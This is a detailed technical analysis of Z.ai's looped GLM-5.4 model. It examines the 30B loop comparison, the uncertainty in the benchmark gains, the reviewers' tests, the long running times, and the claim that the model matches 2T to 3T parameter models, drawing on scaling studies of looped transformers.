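It is not established whether Z.ai drew on Parallel Loop Transformer. Maier's detailed account of the launch post mentions no credit to that paper or to other work on shared caches, but launch posts often omit references that a technical report would include. Z.ai credited DeepSeek for its sparse attention in the GLM-5 report. The resemblance alone does not prove borrowing, because reusing the first cache is a fairly obvious step when a second would take too much memory, and Z.ai had already shared indexers between layers. Still, ByteDance had published the combination of a shared first-loop cache and a short window 13 months before GLM-5.4 appeared, so Z.ai was not the first to use it.

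## What has been measured: the 30B comparison and tests of the released model

Z.ai has published one controlled test of how the loop affects a model's answers, using models 25 times smaller than GLM-5.4. The results for GLM-5.4 itself are a chart of win rates against GLM-5.3 and a handful of reviewers' tests on programming and design tasks.

### The 30B comparison

Z.ai trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model with the same architecture as the GLM-5 base model, one with the loop and one without. Maier reports that both have the same number of parameters and that the looped version took about 10 percent more training computation in total. According to a caption in 李娜's *实测GLM-5.4* (2026), a review for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, the two versions were scored after supervised fine-tuning, a stage of post-training in which a model learns from worked examples. These examples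 were up to 200,000 tokens long. Both versions answered in thinking mode, writing a chain of thought before each answer.

| Test | What it asks | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 30 problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition for school students, with whole-number answers | 19.17% | 30.42% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 graduate-level science questions with four options, hard to answer by searching the web | 47.58% | 56.26% |
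| AA-LCR | 100 questions that require reasoning across long documents | 40.33% | 47.67% |
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 exam questions from many subjects, most with ten options | 71.65% | 75.05% |
| IFBench | About 300 prompts with precise instructions, such as rules about format or wording | 50.20% | 53.47% |

On AIME25, the unlooped model solved an average of 5.75 of the 30 problems and the looped model solved 9.125. Because these scores aren't whole numbers, they must be averages over several attempts at the whole test, and eight attempts fit both exactly. Similarly, the GPQA-Diamond scores fit five attempts and the AA-LCR scores fit three.

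The looped model's outputs were also between 2 and about 15 percent shorter, depending on the test, and most of the reduction was in the chain of thought.

None of the five tests measures programming, although Z.ai built GLM-5.4 for it. TMTPost nevertheless lists code among the abilities that gained most from the loop, along with mathematics and long texts. None of the tests measures only factual recall either, so the table can't confirm or refute Thinking Machines Lab's finding that extra passes do not improve knowledge. MMLU-Pro comes closest, but many of its questions also require calculation or several steps of reasoning.

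### How large and how certain the gains are

The loop raised the AIME25 score by 11 percentage points and the MMLU-Pro score by only 3. TMTPost sees a clear pattern in which the loop helps more on tasks that need longer chains of reasoning. But the model already answered 72 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly without the loop, compared with 19 percent on AIME25, so it had less room to improve on MMLU-Pro. Most of the difference disappears when the gains are measured as the share of wrong answers the loop removed.

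| Test | Gain in points | Share of wrong answers removed | Standard error of the gain, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 11.3 | 14% | 11 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8.7 | 17% | 5 |
| AA-LCR | 7.3 | 12% | 7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.4 | 12% | 0.6 |
| IFBench | 3.3 | 7% | 4 |

By this measure, mathematics gained about as much as the broad exam questions. Only instruction-following clearly gained less, and it is also the test that depends least on long reasoning. The pattern TMTPost described may therefore be real, but it is much weaker than it appears from the raw scores.

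Z.ai published its scores without error margins, so the last column gives a rough estimate of the role of chance. A standard error is the typical size of a random fluctuation, and a gain of less than about two standard errors could easily be luck. The estimates assume that each model tried every question once and that the two models saw different questions. The models actually saw the same questions and probably tried them several times, so the true errors are smaller. Calculating how much smaller would require results for individual questions, which Z.ai has not released.

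The most impressive gain is therefore one of the least certain. With eight attempts, luck in answering those particular 30 problems would give a standard error of at most 4 points, so the looped model is very probably better at them. A different set of 30 problems could still produce a noticeably larger or smaller gain. The gain on MMLU-Pro is only 3.4 points, but that is nearly six standard errors because the benchmark has thousands of questions. All five scores also moved in the same direction, which is some further evidence that the improvement is real.

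Scores also vary by chance between training runs. Two runs with identical settings give slightly different models because the starting weights or the order of the data differ, and adding test questions doesn't remove this variation. The accounts of Z.ai's post mention only one model of each kind. This variation could explain a difference of a few tenths of a point on MMLU-Pro, though 3.4 points would be a lot.

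### What equal parameters leave open

The comparison is good evidence that, for these models, running some parameters twice is worthwhile for a developer who can store at most 30 billion. Both models have the same number of weights, so the looped model's better scores cannot come from extra capacity to store what it learned.

The cause of the gain is less clear, because the two versions may differ in more than the loop. The extra 10 percent of training computation could come entirely from the second pass, or it could include additional data that the unlooped version was not trained on.

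Training only one version on additional data would undermine the comparison. Ten percent more of the same training would hardly raise a mathematics score by more than half, but developers often save their best material on mathematics, science and programming for the last stages of training, where a small amount can have a large effect. If only the looped model saw such material, some of its gain would be due to that material rather than looping. McLeish and colleagues avoided this problem in their conversions by training the original models further with the same amount of computation. Maier thinks Z.ai's design is sensible overall but points out that it is not compute-matched.

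The looped model also does more work when it answers. If the 30B model repeats the same share of its layers as GLM-5.4, each token takes 36 percent more computation. On GPQA-Diamond the looped model's outputs were 11.7 percent shorter, according to 李娜, so the computation for one answer changes by a factor of

1.36 × 0.883 ≈ 1.20

The looped model used about 20 percent more computation per answer on that test. Across all five tests, its outputs were 2 to 15 percent shorter, and it used 16 to 33 percent more computation per answer. An ordinary model could use the same extra computation by thinking longer or by having more active parameters, but Z.ai tested neither in the published comparison. I guess that thinking 20 percent longer would gain an ordinary model much less than 8.7 points on GPQA-Diamond. A larger ordinary model would be a serious competitor, and that is the comparison that matters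 for Z.ai's claim to match models with trillions of parameters.

### The low starting scores

Maier notes that 19 percent on AIME25 is very low for a model that reasons before it answers. These models also score far below Z.ai's flagships on the other tests. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), GLM-5.2 scores 89 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 71 percent on AA-LCR. Even with the loop, the 30B model scores 56 and 48 percent.

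Part of the gap is due to size. Much of the rest is probably due to training, since the only training listed in the caption in 李娜's review is supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually follows, and it improves a model's mathematics more than any other stage.

The published numbers give no evidence on whether the gap between the two 30B versions would have stayed as large after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning might have narrowed it by teaching the unlooped model to solve many of the problems that the looped one solved thanks to its second pass. It could also have widened the gap, because the looped model does more computation per token, succeeds more often, and so has more good attempts to learn from.

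The 30B model's percentage-point gains cannot carry over to the flagship, either. GLM-5.2 gets 11 percent of GPQA-Diamond questions wrong. If a loop removed 17 percent of those errors, as it did at 30B, the score would rise from 89 to about 91 percent. That improvement would be useful but hard to detect on a test with 198 questions.

The low scores are useful in one respect, because a difference between the two models would be harder to see if both scored around 95 percent. The experiment is good evidence that the loop can help a model of this size at this stage of training, but weak evidence about how much it helps a model 25 times larger that has been through all the later stages.

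### Why the answers became shorter

Z.ai attributes the shorter outputs to some of the reasoning moving from the written text into the extra depth of the loop. If this is true, people can read less of the model's reasoning. The explanation is plausible, because the second pass may complete a step that the unlooped model has to write down.

But the looped model also solved more problems, and that alone can shorten the average output, because models tend to write more when they are stuck and try one approach after another. Suppose both versions write 10,000 tokens when they solve a question and 20,000 when they fail. At Z.ai's GPQA-Diamond scores, the unlooped model would average 15,242 tokens and the looped model 14,374. That reduction of nearly 6 percent is about half of what Z.ai measured, and it requires no change in how the model reasons.

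The lengths in this example are invented, and the real effect could be larger or smaller. Z.ai could separate the two explanations by comparing output lengths only on questions that both versions answered correctly. If the looped model still wrote less on those questions, Z.ai's interpretation would be much more convincing. Maier adds that the additional training could also have affected the length.

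### The win-rate chart

The only result Z.ai has published for GLM-5.4 itself is a chart in its developer documentation that compares the model with GLM-5.3. According to Maier, the chart shows that GLM-5.4 won 51.1 percent of the comparisons, tied 25.7 percent and lost 23.1 percent. Excluding ties, it won 69 percent.

This is a clear lead, but GLM-5.4 still did no better than its predecessor in nearly half of the comparisons. Z.ai doesn't say what the tasks were, how many it used, or who judged the results.

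The choice of tasks and judges matters much more than the missing sample size, because even with only about 40 comparisons, a lead this large would be unlikely to come from luck. GLM-5.3 accepts only text, so tasks with images would give GLM-5.4 an obvious advantage. If the tasks were animations and 3D scenes like those in Z.ai's demonstrations, the chart may be weak evidence of how well GLM-5.4 fixes bugs in a large program. Judges, human or AI, also often prefer the longer and more elaborate of two results, which would favor a model that spends hours adding detail.

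The chart also does not isolate the loop's effect. Between the two versions, Z.ai added vision and presumably repeated much of the post-training. GLM-5.3 had improved greatly on GLM-5.2 through post-training alone, so a win rate this large would not be surprising even without a loop.

TMTPost finds the lack of other results odd, because Z.ai normally publishes benchmark scores with every release and did so on the day GLM-5.3 came out. The reason may be innocent, such as a hurried launch, or the scores may have been no better than those of competitors.

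### What reviewers found

Several reviewers tried GLM-5.4 in the first nine days after its launch. They mostly liked the results and disliked the wait.

The TMTPost review, by the Chinese outlet Guangzhui Intelligence, compared GLM-5.4 with GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. The first task was to design a gym as a rotatable 3D scene. GLM-5.3's scene flickered and had a yoga area with loose balls between two weight-training areas. GLM-5.4 produced a bright room with clearly separated areas and the most equipment of the three. But it began with more than ten minutes of thinking, which the reviewer complained had produced trees and roads unrelated to a gym. GPT-6.2 Sol finished the whole task in ten minutes and added a web page that explained the design.

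The second task was the Hanging Gardens of Babylon. GLM-5.4 made what the reviewer considered the most complete scene, with terraces of blue glazed brick. The reviewer first thought the color was a mistake, then found that the Babylonians had used such bricks on the Ishtar Gate. In GLM-5.3's version, water flowed up the waterfalls. GLM-5.4 took over two hours, while GPT-6.2 Sol took less than 20 minutes. The reviewer suspects that Z.ai may have been limiting the new model's speed because of high demand, which would partly explain the two hours. Overall, the reviewer was still "a little disappointed".

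李娜's review compared GLM-5.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra on three tasks about an international summit in Shenzhen: a 3D exhibition hall, a browser trading game, and a 60-second explanatory video. Each model also had to revise its work once. In the game, the player runs an export company for twelve rounds. GLM-5.4 put the map, orders and stock on one screen, while GPT-6.2 Astra made a longer page that the player has to scroll. The testers preferred GLM-5.4's design in all three tasks, although they found GPT-6.2 Astra's video easier to read. They judged mainly by looks and ease of use, so the review contains little about code quality.

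A third Chinese review, 星海情报局's *AI用上“聚能环”，一节更比六节强？* (2026), asked for an animated picture in the style of a famous Song dynasty scroll. GLM-5.4 drew boats that disappear behind a bridge and come out on the other side, and lamps that light up the windows at night. The reviewer was delighted with the result but called the running time "very, very, very long". The reviewer had also planned a second task, a working model of a V8 engine, but did not complete it.

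In a much smaller test, which Willison gives every new model, GLM-5.4 drew a pelican riding a bicycle. Its drawings looked about as good as GLM-5.3's at low, high and max effort. At max, the bicycle had an odd bar at the front and did not look as if it could steer. The task is partly a joke, and a single short drawing gives a model little opportunity to use long reasoning.

Speed was also the weak point in early coding tests reported by the technology site TechRepublic. According to Maier, GLM-5.4 at max effort took about four times as long as a competing model to finish all the tests.

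| Test | GLM-5.4 | Competitor | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 李娜, trading game | 385 minutes | 20.7 minutes (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 19 |
| TMTPost, Hanging Gardens | Over 2 hours | Under 20 minutes (GPT-6.2 Sol) | More than 6 |

The reviewers chose only a few tasks and knew which model had produced each result. Nobody repeated a task to see how much the outcome varies, so the reviews are only anecdotal evidence of quality. The differences in time are stronger evidence because they are large, all point the same way and do not depend on taste.

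### Why GLM-5.4 takes so long

The loop runs 28 of the model's layers twice, which adds at most about 36 percent to the time for each token. This explains only part of the 385 minutes that 李娜's trading game took. Without the loop, and with nothing else changed, it would still have taken at least 283 minutes, nearly 14 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra took.

The number of tokens explains far more. For the game, GLM-5.4 wrote about 516,000 tokens in 183 requests (a request is one call from the coding tool to the model). That is about 20 times as many tokens as GPT-6.2 Astra, which wrote about 26,000 in 39 requests. Both systems worked at nearly the same speed, with GLM-5.4 writing 22 tokens per second of running time and GPT-6.2 Astra writing 21. Over all three tasks, GLM-5.4 wrote about 1.48 million tokens and GPT-6.2 Astra wrote about 76,000.

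As with the game, GLM-5.4 wrote far more and ran far longer on the exhibition hall and the video. This is partly due to the coding tools, which influence how often a model checks its work and when it stops.

Z.ai gives much higher speeds than 22 tokens per second. Maier reports up to 200 when demand is low and 70 to 80 at busy times. Z.ai partly credits fused kernels for the speed. These are programs that combine several steps of the computation so that the processor moves data less often. The figures describe how fast the model produces text once it has started. In agent work, it also has to read the files and error messages the tool sends, and wait while programs run. At 75 tokens per second, writing 516,000 tokens would take just under two hours of the 385 minutes. The remaining four and a half hours must have gone into those other steps, unless the service ran more slowly than Z.ai says.

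Even at 200 tokens per second, the writing would still have taken 43 minutes, twice as long as GPT-6.2 Astra needed for the entire game.

The cost of using GLM-5.4 matters less than the time it takes. The model costs as much as its predecessor, and at $4.40 per million output tokens, the output for all three of 李娜's tasks would cost about $6.50. Input is charged separately and can cost more than the output in agent work, since every request resends much of the previous text. Coding Plan subscribers use quota instead. Aleinikov (2026) reports in *GLM-5.4 Explained* that Z.ai raised the plan's weekly token allowance by 50 percent, which is generous but not nearly enough for a model that writes several times as much.

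### Marathon thinking

Z.ai knows about the problem, which it calls "marathon thinking". Maier reports that the company says the long reflection improves accuracy but takes time and costs money.

That may be true on average, but Z.ai has not published how much the extra thinking improves accuracy. The ten minutes in the gym test show how it can go wrong. At 70 to 80 tokens per second, GLM-5.4 would have written about 45,000 tokens in that time, slightly more than the average of 43,000 that GLM-5.2 used per task on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis.

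Long outputs were common in the GLM-5 family before Z.ai added the loop. GLM-5.1 averaged 26,000 tokens per task on the same index, and GLM-5.2 wrote about two-thirds more. GLM-5.2 also wrote more than its main open-weight competitors at the time, which used between 24,000 and 37,000. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* describes the next model as very verbose, with 170 million tokens for the whole index against a median of 72 million for comparable models. GLM-5.3 has no loop, so looping can't be the original cause of the long outputs. No published test shows whether it made them longer or shorter in GLM-5.4.

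Reinforcement learning is a more likely cause. If training rewards a correct final result and doesn't penalize length, a model learns to check its work again because checking sometimes finds a mistake. This can become a habit that the model follows even on easy tasks. Users can limit it to some extent with the effort setting. Aleinikov, who ran no benchmarks and relies partly on other developers' reports, recommends lowering the setting for simple requests, because at max effort even trivial ones can run into time limits. The setting changes how much reasoning the model writes, but the loop makes two passes at every effort level.

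### How shorter answers and very long runs fit together

Z.ai's experiment and the reviews of GLM-5.4 made different comparisons, so their results don't contradict each other. In Z.ai's experiment, a 30B model with a loop produced outputs up to 15 percent shorter than an almost identical model without one. The reviewers found that GLM-5.4 produced many times as much output as its competitors, but those models came from other companies, had different training and ran in different tools. Similarly, Inkling 2 Mini's developer credits the loop with saving tokens, but the model produced 38 percent more output than Qwen3.8 27B.

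The tasks differ as well. A GPQA-Diamond question takes one answer, while the trading game took 183 requests. For agent work, the total is

total tokens = number of requests × tokens per request

and the loop could reduce the second factor while something else increases the first. Suppose an ordinary version of GLM-5.4 would make 60 requests of 3,000 tokens each for some task, or 180,000 tokens in total. The loop shortens each response by 12 percent, to 2,640 tokens. If a new habit of checking its own work then leads the model to make 180 requests instead of 60, the total rises to about 475,000. The loop has saved 12 percent, and the user still waits more than twice as long.

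Post-training is the most likely source of such a habit, and the 30B models had not been through all of it. They produced their outputs while still learning to imitate worked examples, whose writers had decided when to stop. GLM-5.4 has since learned from its own attempts. So the 30B result can't be used to predict that GLM-5.4 will use few tokens. TMTPost makes that prediction when it calls the shorter outputs a direct benefit for subscribers who pay by the token. The same review also describes a run of more than two hours.

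A simple, direct test would be to give GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 the same tasks in the same tool at the same effort and count the tokens. TMTPost's reviewer ran both models but did not report how long GLM-5.3 took, and Willison's drawing tasks are too short to be informative.

### Independent benchmark results

Coverage up to 4 December contains no independent benchmark scores for GLM-5.4. The main reason is probably that Z.ai opened the API only on 2 December, as IT之家 reported. Testers could have started earlier, since Willison found that a Coding Plan key also worked with Z.ai's general API, but the plan's quota would have made a large test difficult.

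Cost is not a major obstacle now to testing GLM-5.4 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis spent $1,238.50 to run GLM-5.3 through the index's nine tests. At the same price per token, GLM-5.4 would cost about the same, or a few times more if it thinks for as long as it did in the reviews. Its score could be compared directly with GLM-5.3's 60, and the token count would show whether the problem of excessively long thinking has become worse.

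Even when Z.ai releases the weights, researchers won't be able to measure how much the loop contributed by switching off the second pass. The result will be misleading because the layers have adapted to running twice and would do worse in a single pass than if they had never been in a loop. A fair comparison needs a second model of 750 billion parameters that went through the same additional training without the loop. Hardly anyone except Z.ai could afford to train it, and the company may already have a partial version from its own trials at that size.

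## Does a 750B looped model match one of 2T to 3T parameters?

In the launch post, as quoted by Maier, Z.ai says GLM-5.4 reaches "intelligence levels comparable to 2T-3T parameter models". That would mean it matches models 2.7 to 4 times its size. Some coverage treats this as established, including 中财网's *智谱GLM-5.4 Loop架构突破 参数不增性能跃升* (2026), a summary of analysts' notes.

### What Z.ai does not specify

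Z.ai does not name the larger models, and their age matters as much as their size. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters when Meta previewed it in April 2025. Matching a model of that generation would be much easier than matching one from late 2026.

Z.ai presumably means total parameters, but two models with 2 trillion total parameters can differ greatly in how much computation they do. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token, seven times as many as the GLM-5 base model. Another mixture of experts with the same total as Behemoth could use only 40 billion.

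"Intelligence" is just as vague. It could mean programming, mathematics, factual knowledge or an average of many tests, and a loop may help with some of these much more than others. Z.ai also doesn't say whether the models may write equally long chains of thought. A smaller model can sometimes make up for its size by reasoning for longer, and GLM-5.4 does reason for longer.

Finally, Z.ai does not separate the effect of the loop from the effect of post-training. GLM-5.4 could match a 2T model because Z.ai is better at post-training, even if the second pass adds very little.

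### If the second pass were as good as new layers

A simple reference case is to suppose that the second pass is worth as much as 28 additional layers with their own weights. GLM-5.4 would then be equivalent to an ordinary model with 106 layers instead of 78:

750 billion × 106/78 ≈ 1.02 trillion parameters

This estimate assumes that all layers are the same size. The base model's published dimensions allow a slightly better one. Each mixture-of-experts layer holds about 9.9 billion parameters, so the 28 repeated layers hold about 277 billion. Adding a second set of these layers to the 750 billion total gives 1.03 trillion, about half of Z.ai's lower figure of 2 trillion.

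The more important assumption is that a repeated layer is as useful as a new one. New layers could learn to do something different from the originals, while repeated layers have to do both jobs with the same weights. The second pass is therefore probably worth less than 28 new layers.

The loop also increases computation, which total parameters do not capture. Some engineers use a rough rule that a mixture of experts performs like an ordinary model whose size is

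√(total parameters × active parameters)

If the second pass counts as new layers, GLM-5.4 has 1.03 trillion total parameters and about 54 billion active ones. An unlooped model with 40 billion active parameters would need about 1.4 trillion total parameters to reach the same value. The rule has little evidence behind it, but it favors Z.ai more, and its estimate is still well below 2 trillion.

### A measured exchange rate

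Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what repeated layers are worth compared with new ones. They trained four types of model, all with 20 layer runs per token. Each looped type has two entry layers and two exit layers, which leaves 16 runs for the middle:

| Passes | Different layers in the middle | Parameters compared with the unlooped model |
|---|---|---|
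| 1 (no loop) | 16 | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 61% |
| 4 | 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 2 | 31% |

At a given width, all four models do nearly the same amount of computation per token. If repeating a layer were as good as adding one, they would predict text equally well.

The team trained 116 models with 11 million to 1.1 billion parameters on educational web text, using six different computation budgets. It then fitted one formula to all the results:

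L = E + A · (N₁ + r^φ · N₂)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

L is the model's error in predicting text it has not seen. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The middle term is the error from having too few parameters, and the last term is the error from having too little training data, where D is the amount of data. N₁ counts the parameters in layers that run once, N₂ counts those in the repeated block, and r is the number of passes. The other letters are constants that the team estimated from the results.

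The expression in brackets is the effective number of parameters, the size of an unlooped model that would have the same error after training on the same amount of data. The exponent φ (phi) determines how much the repeated block contributes. If φ is 0, passes after the first add nothing, and if it is 1, two passes through a block are as good as two different blocks.

The best-fitting exponent was 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. A block run twice is therefore worth 2^0.46, or 1.38, separate blocks, so the second pass adds 38 percent of what a new block would. For example, a 410-million-parameter model with four passes performs like an unlooped model of 580 million parameters but takes as much compute to train as an unlooped model of 1 billion.

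With equal training computation, the looped models always had a higher error than the unlooped ones. The difference was 0.03 to 0.06 nats (the unit of L) with two passes and 0.09 to 0.12 nats with eight. A difference of 0.05 nats means the looped model gives the correct next token about 5 percent less probability on average.

These results held up in further tests. When the team repeated the experiment with 18- and 24-layer runs, the combined estimate was 0.47. The team also trained an unlooped model and one with four passes on 47 billion tokens each, using about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment. The gap between them was within the range measured for four passes in that experiment.

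The exponent depends on how the loop works. It fell to 0.38 when the team backpropagated through only the later half of the passes, a shortcut similar to Huginn's. It rose to 0.65 with hyperconnections, which carry two parallel versions of the hidden state between passes and learn how to mix them. GLM-5.4's gate also learns how much of each pass to keep, so its exponent could be above 0.46. But the gate appears to work on a single hidden state, so 0.65 may be too high.

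### What the exchange rate gives for GLM-5.4

With 473 billion parameters outside the loop and 277 billion inside it, the formula gives GLM-5.4 an effective size of

473 + 2^0.46 × 277 ≈ 854 billion parameters

The loop would therefore have the same effect as adding about 100 billion parameters. The next table gives this estimate for different values of φ, including two that Schwethelm and colleagues measured on reading comprehension tests.

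| Exponent φ | Where it comes from | Value of the second pass, in new blocks | Effective size of GLM-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | Shortened error tracing | 0.30 | 830B |
| 0.46 | Main experiment | 0.38 | 850B |
| 0.65 | Hyperconnections | 0.57 | 910B |
| 0.71 | Reading comprehension, main experiment | 0.64 | 930B |
| 0.94 | Reading comprehension, hyperconnections | 0.92 | 1,000B |
| 1 | Reference case | 1 | 1,030B |

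For the looped model to match one with 2 trillion parameters, the second pass would have to help as much as adding 4.5 new blocks, or about 127 layers. Matching a 3-trillion-parameter model would take the equivalent of 8.1 new blocks, or about 228 layers.

The 854 billion estimate is uncertain, partly because GLM-5.4 is about 660 times as large as the largest model used to derive the formula. Those models also had the loop from the start of training, whereas Z.ai added it to a finished base model. Schwethelm and colleagues list such conversions among the methods that still need measuring.

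GLM-5.4 also differs from the small models in using a mixture of experts. The small models apply every parameter in a layer to every token, so the second pass uses the same weights as the first. If GLM-5.4's router often picks different experts on the second pass, that pass would be more like running new layers, which would raise φ.

These differences could move the estimate by a hundred billion parameters or more in either direction, but probably not to 2 trillion, since even φ = 1 gives only half that. To reach 2 trillion, the second pass would have to be several times as valuable as new layers, and the team never found an exponent above 1.

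### Why reasoning may gain more

The formula measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and predicting most of its words takes no long chain of reasoning. Z.ai could reply that its claim is about harder tasks, where depth matters more.

The best support for this comes from Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. They argue that many reasoning problems require many steps but not many different weights. To add a list of numbers, for example, a model can repeat the same procedure. In their experiments, a single layer run 12 times could add as many as 32 three-digit numbers almost as accurately as 12 different layers.

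They also trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. The largest was an ordinary model with 24 layers and about 1 billion parameters. A looped model ran 12 layers twice, so it did the same amount of computation with half as many layer weights. They compared both with an ordinary 12-layer model. All columns except perplexity show scores in percent. The last column covers short puzzles, such as working out which value a variable holds.

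| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Questions answered from memory | Math word problems | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, one pass | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, two passes | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 24 layers, one pass | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

On perplexity and questions answered from memory, the second pass gave a little over a third of the improvement that 12 new layers gave. That is close to the formula's 38 percent, although the two figures measure slightly different things. On word problems and puzzles, the looped model beat the model with twice as many layers. So a second pass can help more than new layers, at least for some kinds of reasoning in models of this size.

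On word problems, the second pass gained 7.6 points and the 12 new layers gained only 2.6, a ratio of almost three to one. If the second pass in GLM-5.4 were also worth three new blocks, the model would be equivalent to one of about 1.6 trillion parameters, still short of 2 trillion. This estimate is extremely favorable to the looped model because it uses the best of several results, and the 2.6-point gain is small enough for chance to change the ratio a lot.

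Schwethelm and colleagues could not confirm the advantage. They tested their models on 18 tasks, including math word problems and similar puzzles, where looped and unlooped models differed no more than repeated training runs did. Their largest models used only about a quarter of the training computation of Saunshi's, so the benefit may not have appeared yet. The lack of a clear difference still mildly favors looping, because the looped models had far fewer parameters.

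### Ouro: small looped models that match larger ones

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues made a claim much like Z.ai's, but supported it with test scores. Their Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run all their layers four times. The team trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens and reports that the models match ordinary ones with up to 12 billion parameters.

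On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the smaller Ouro model scored 71.0, the same as Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model almost three times its size. On the mathematics test MATH500, it scored 82.4, compared with 59.6 for Qwen3-4B. The larger Ouro model scored 55.7 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 53.7 for Qwen3-8B.

This is good evidence that a looped model can compete with ordinary models several times its size, but weaker evidence that looping is the cause. The Ouro and Qwen models were trained on different data, and Ouro's later training stages included a lot of mathematics and worked reasoning. That material probably explains much of Ouro's 23-point lead on MATH500.

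With four passes, the 2.6-billion-parameter model also does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters, so it is not surprising that it performs like one. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that training computation rises in proportion. Ouro saves memory, which is valuable on a phone or a small server, but it does not match the quality of a 12-billion-parameter model with the computation of a 2.6-billion-parameter one.

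GLM-5.4 runs only 36 percent more layers than its base model. The table compares its claimed advantage with those of smaller looped models, including several from earlier sections.

| Looped model | Ordinary model of similar quality | Ratio of parameters | Layer runs compared with a single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 2.6B | Up to 12B | Up to 4.6 | 4 times |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4B | 2.9 | 4 times |
| Mixture-of-Recursions | About twice as large | 2 | Up to 2 times |
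| Parcae 770M | 1.3B | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| Parallel Loop Transformer 40B | 60B | 1.5 | 2 times |
| Schwethelm and colleagues, 410M | 580M | 1.4 | 2.5 times |
| GLM-5.4, as Z.ai claims | 2T to 3T | 2.7 to 4 | 1.36 times |

In the earlier cases, the ratio of parameters is never much higher than the increase in layer runs. For GLM-5.4, it would be two to three times that increase. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Z.ai, because most of the other models use all their parameters for every token. A mixture of experts can double its total parameters by adding experts that each token rarely uses, and these parameters help less. That makes a 2T model easier to match, but not enough for a 36 percent increase in computation to equal a fourfold increase in size.

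### Passes help a model use knowledge, not store more of it

The Ouro team also tested why looping helps. To measure how much models can memorize, it trained small looped and unlooped models on invented biographies, with facts such as a person's birthplace and employer. Because the facts were made up, the team could calculate exactly how much information each model had memorized. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so running the layers again did not let a model store more facts.

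Other experiments tested how well the models could use what they knew. In one, they had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing down intermediate steps. In another, they had to combine several facts to answer a question. The looped models did better on these tasks than unlooped ones with the same number of parameters, and they learned to combine facts from fewer examples.

At 2 bits per parameter, a 750-billion-parameter model could store about 190 gigabytes of facts, and models of 2 and 3 trillion could store 500 and 750 gigabytes. These amounts are only illustrative, since a mixture of experts may store less per parameter and real training data differs from invented biographies. The ratio matters more. If storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 2T model could store about 2.7 times as much knowledge as GLM-5.4, however many passes GLM-5.4 makes.

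Looping can still raise scores on knowledge tests. In Saunshi's experiment, the second pass improved answers from memory by about one point, and Schwethelm and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.58 on factual questions, higher than for general text. This doesn't contradict the Ouro result, because a model may store a fact but fail to retrieve it, and another pass can help with retrieval. In both Saunshi's and Schwethelm's studies, the unlooped model with more parameters performed best on factual questions. Thinking Machines Lab found no gain in factual knowledge from more passes.

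GLM-5.4 is therefore least likely to match a 2T model when it has to answer obscure questions from memory. The disadvantage is smaller in agent work, because the model can look facts up in documentation or on the web.

### Z.ai's best case

The strongest argument for Z.ai is that a large increase in parameters buys a fairly small improvement. In the formula above, the exponent α is about 0.2. Going from 750 billion to 2 trillion parameters would reduce the part of the error that depends on model size by only 18 percent:

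(2000/750)^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82

The loop, at an effective 854 billion parameters, would reduce it by less than 3 percent, about a seventh as much. But the loop does not have to make up the whole difference, because GLM-5.4 also had further training, possibly on better data, and then post-training. If the loop helps reasoning more than it helps general prediction, the remaining gap on programming and mathematics could be small enough for those other improvements to close.

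That makes the claim plausible for finished products on reasoning tasks. It is much less plausible as a description of what looping does.

### The unlooped GLM-5.3 against a 2.8T model

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is in this size range, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to 快科技's *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026). No published table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.4, but Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 compares it with the two GLM models before GLM-5.4. Those two models share a base model, have about 753 billion parameters each, and don't use a loop.

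| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 (2.8T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| Toolathlon Verified | 59.9 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| AutomationBench | 26.2 | 48.2 | 46.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 | 27.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | 59.8 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (a rating, not a percentage) | 1508 | 1769 | 1682 |

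GLM-5.2 scored lower than Kimi K3 on all eight tests. GLM-5.3 scored higher on five and was less than a point behind on two of the other three. Post-training alone took a model of this size from clearly behind a 2.8T model to roughly level with it.

Z.ai could therefore have said almost the same thing about GLM-5.3 in August, before it had a looped model. If GLM-5.4 is at least as good as GLM-5.3, as the win-rate chart suggests, it is probably comparable to Kimi K3 on tasks like these. The claim may well be true in this sense, but that would not be evidence that the loop works.

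Z.ai itself ran many of the tests in the table, with its own settings, although Artificial Analysis evaluated GDPval-AA. A few of the differences are too small to mean anything. The tests concentrate on programming, security and tool use, and models could use tools even on Humanity's Last Exam. None measures how much a model knows without looking anything up, where Kimi K3's size should help most.

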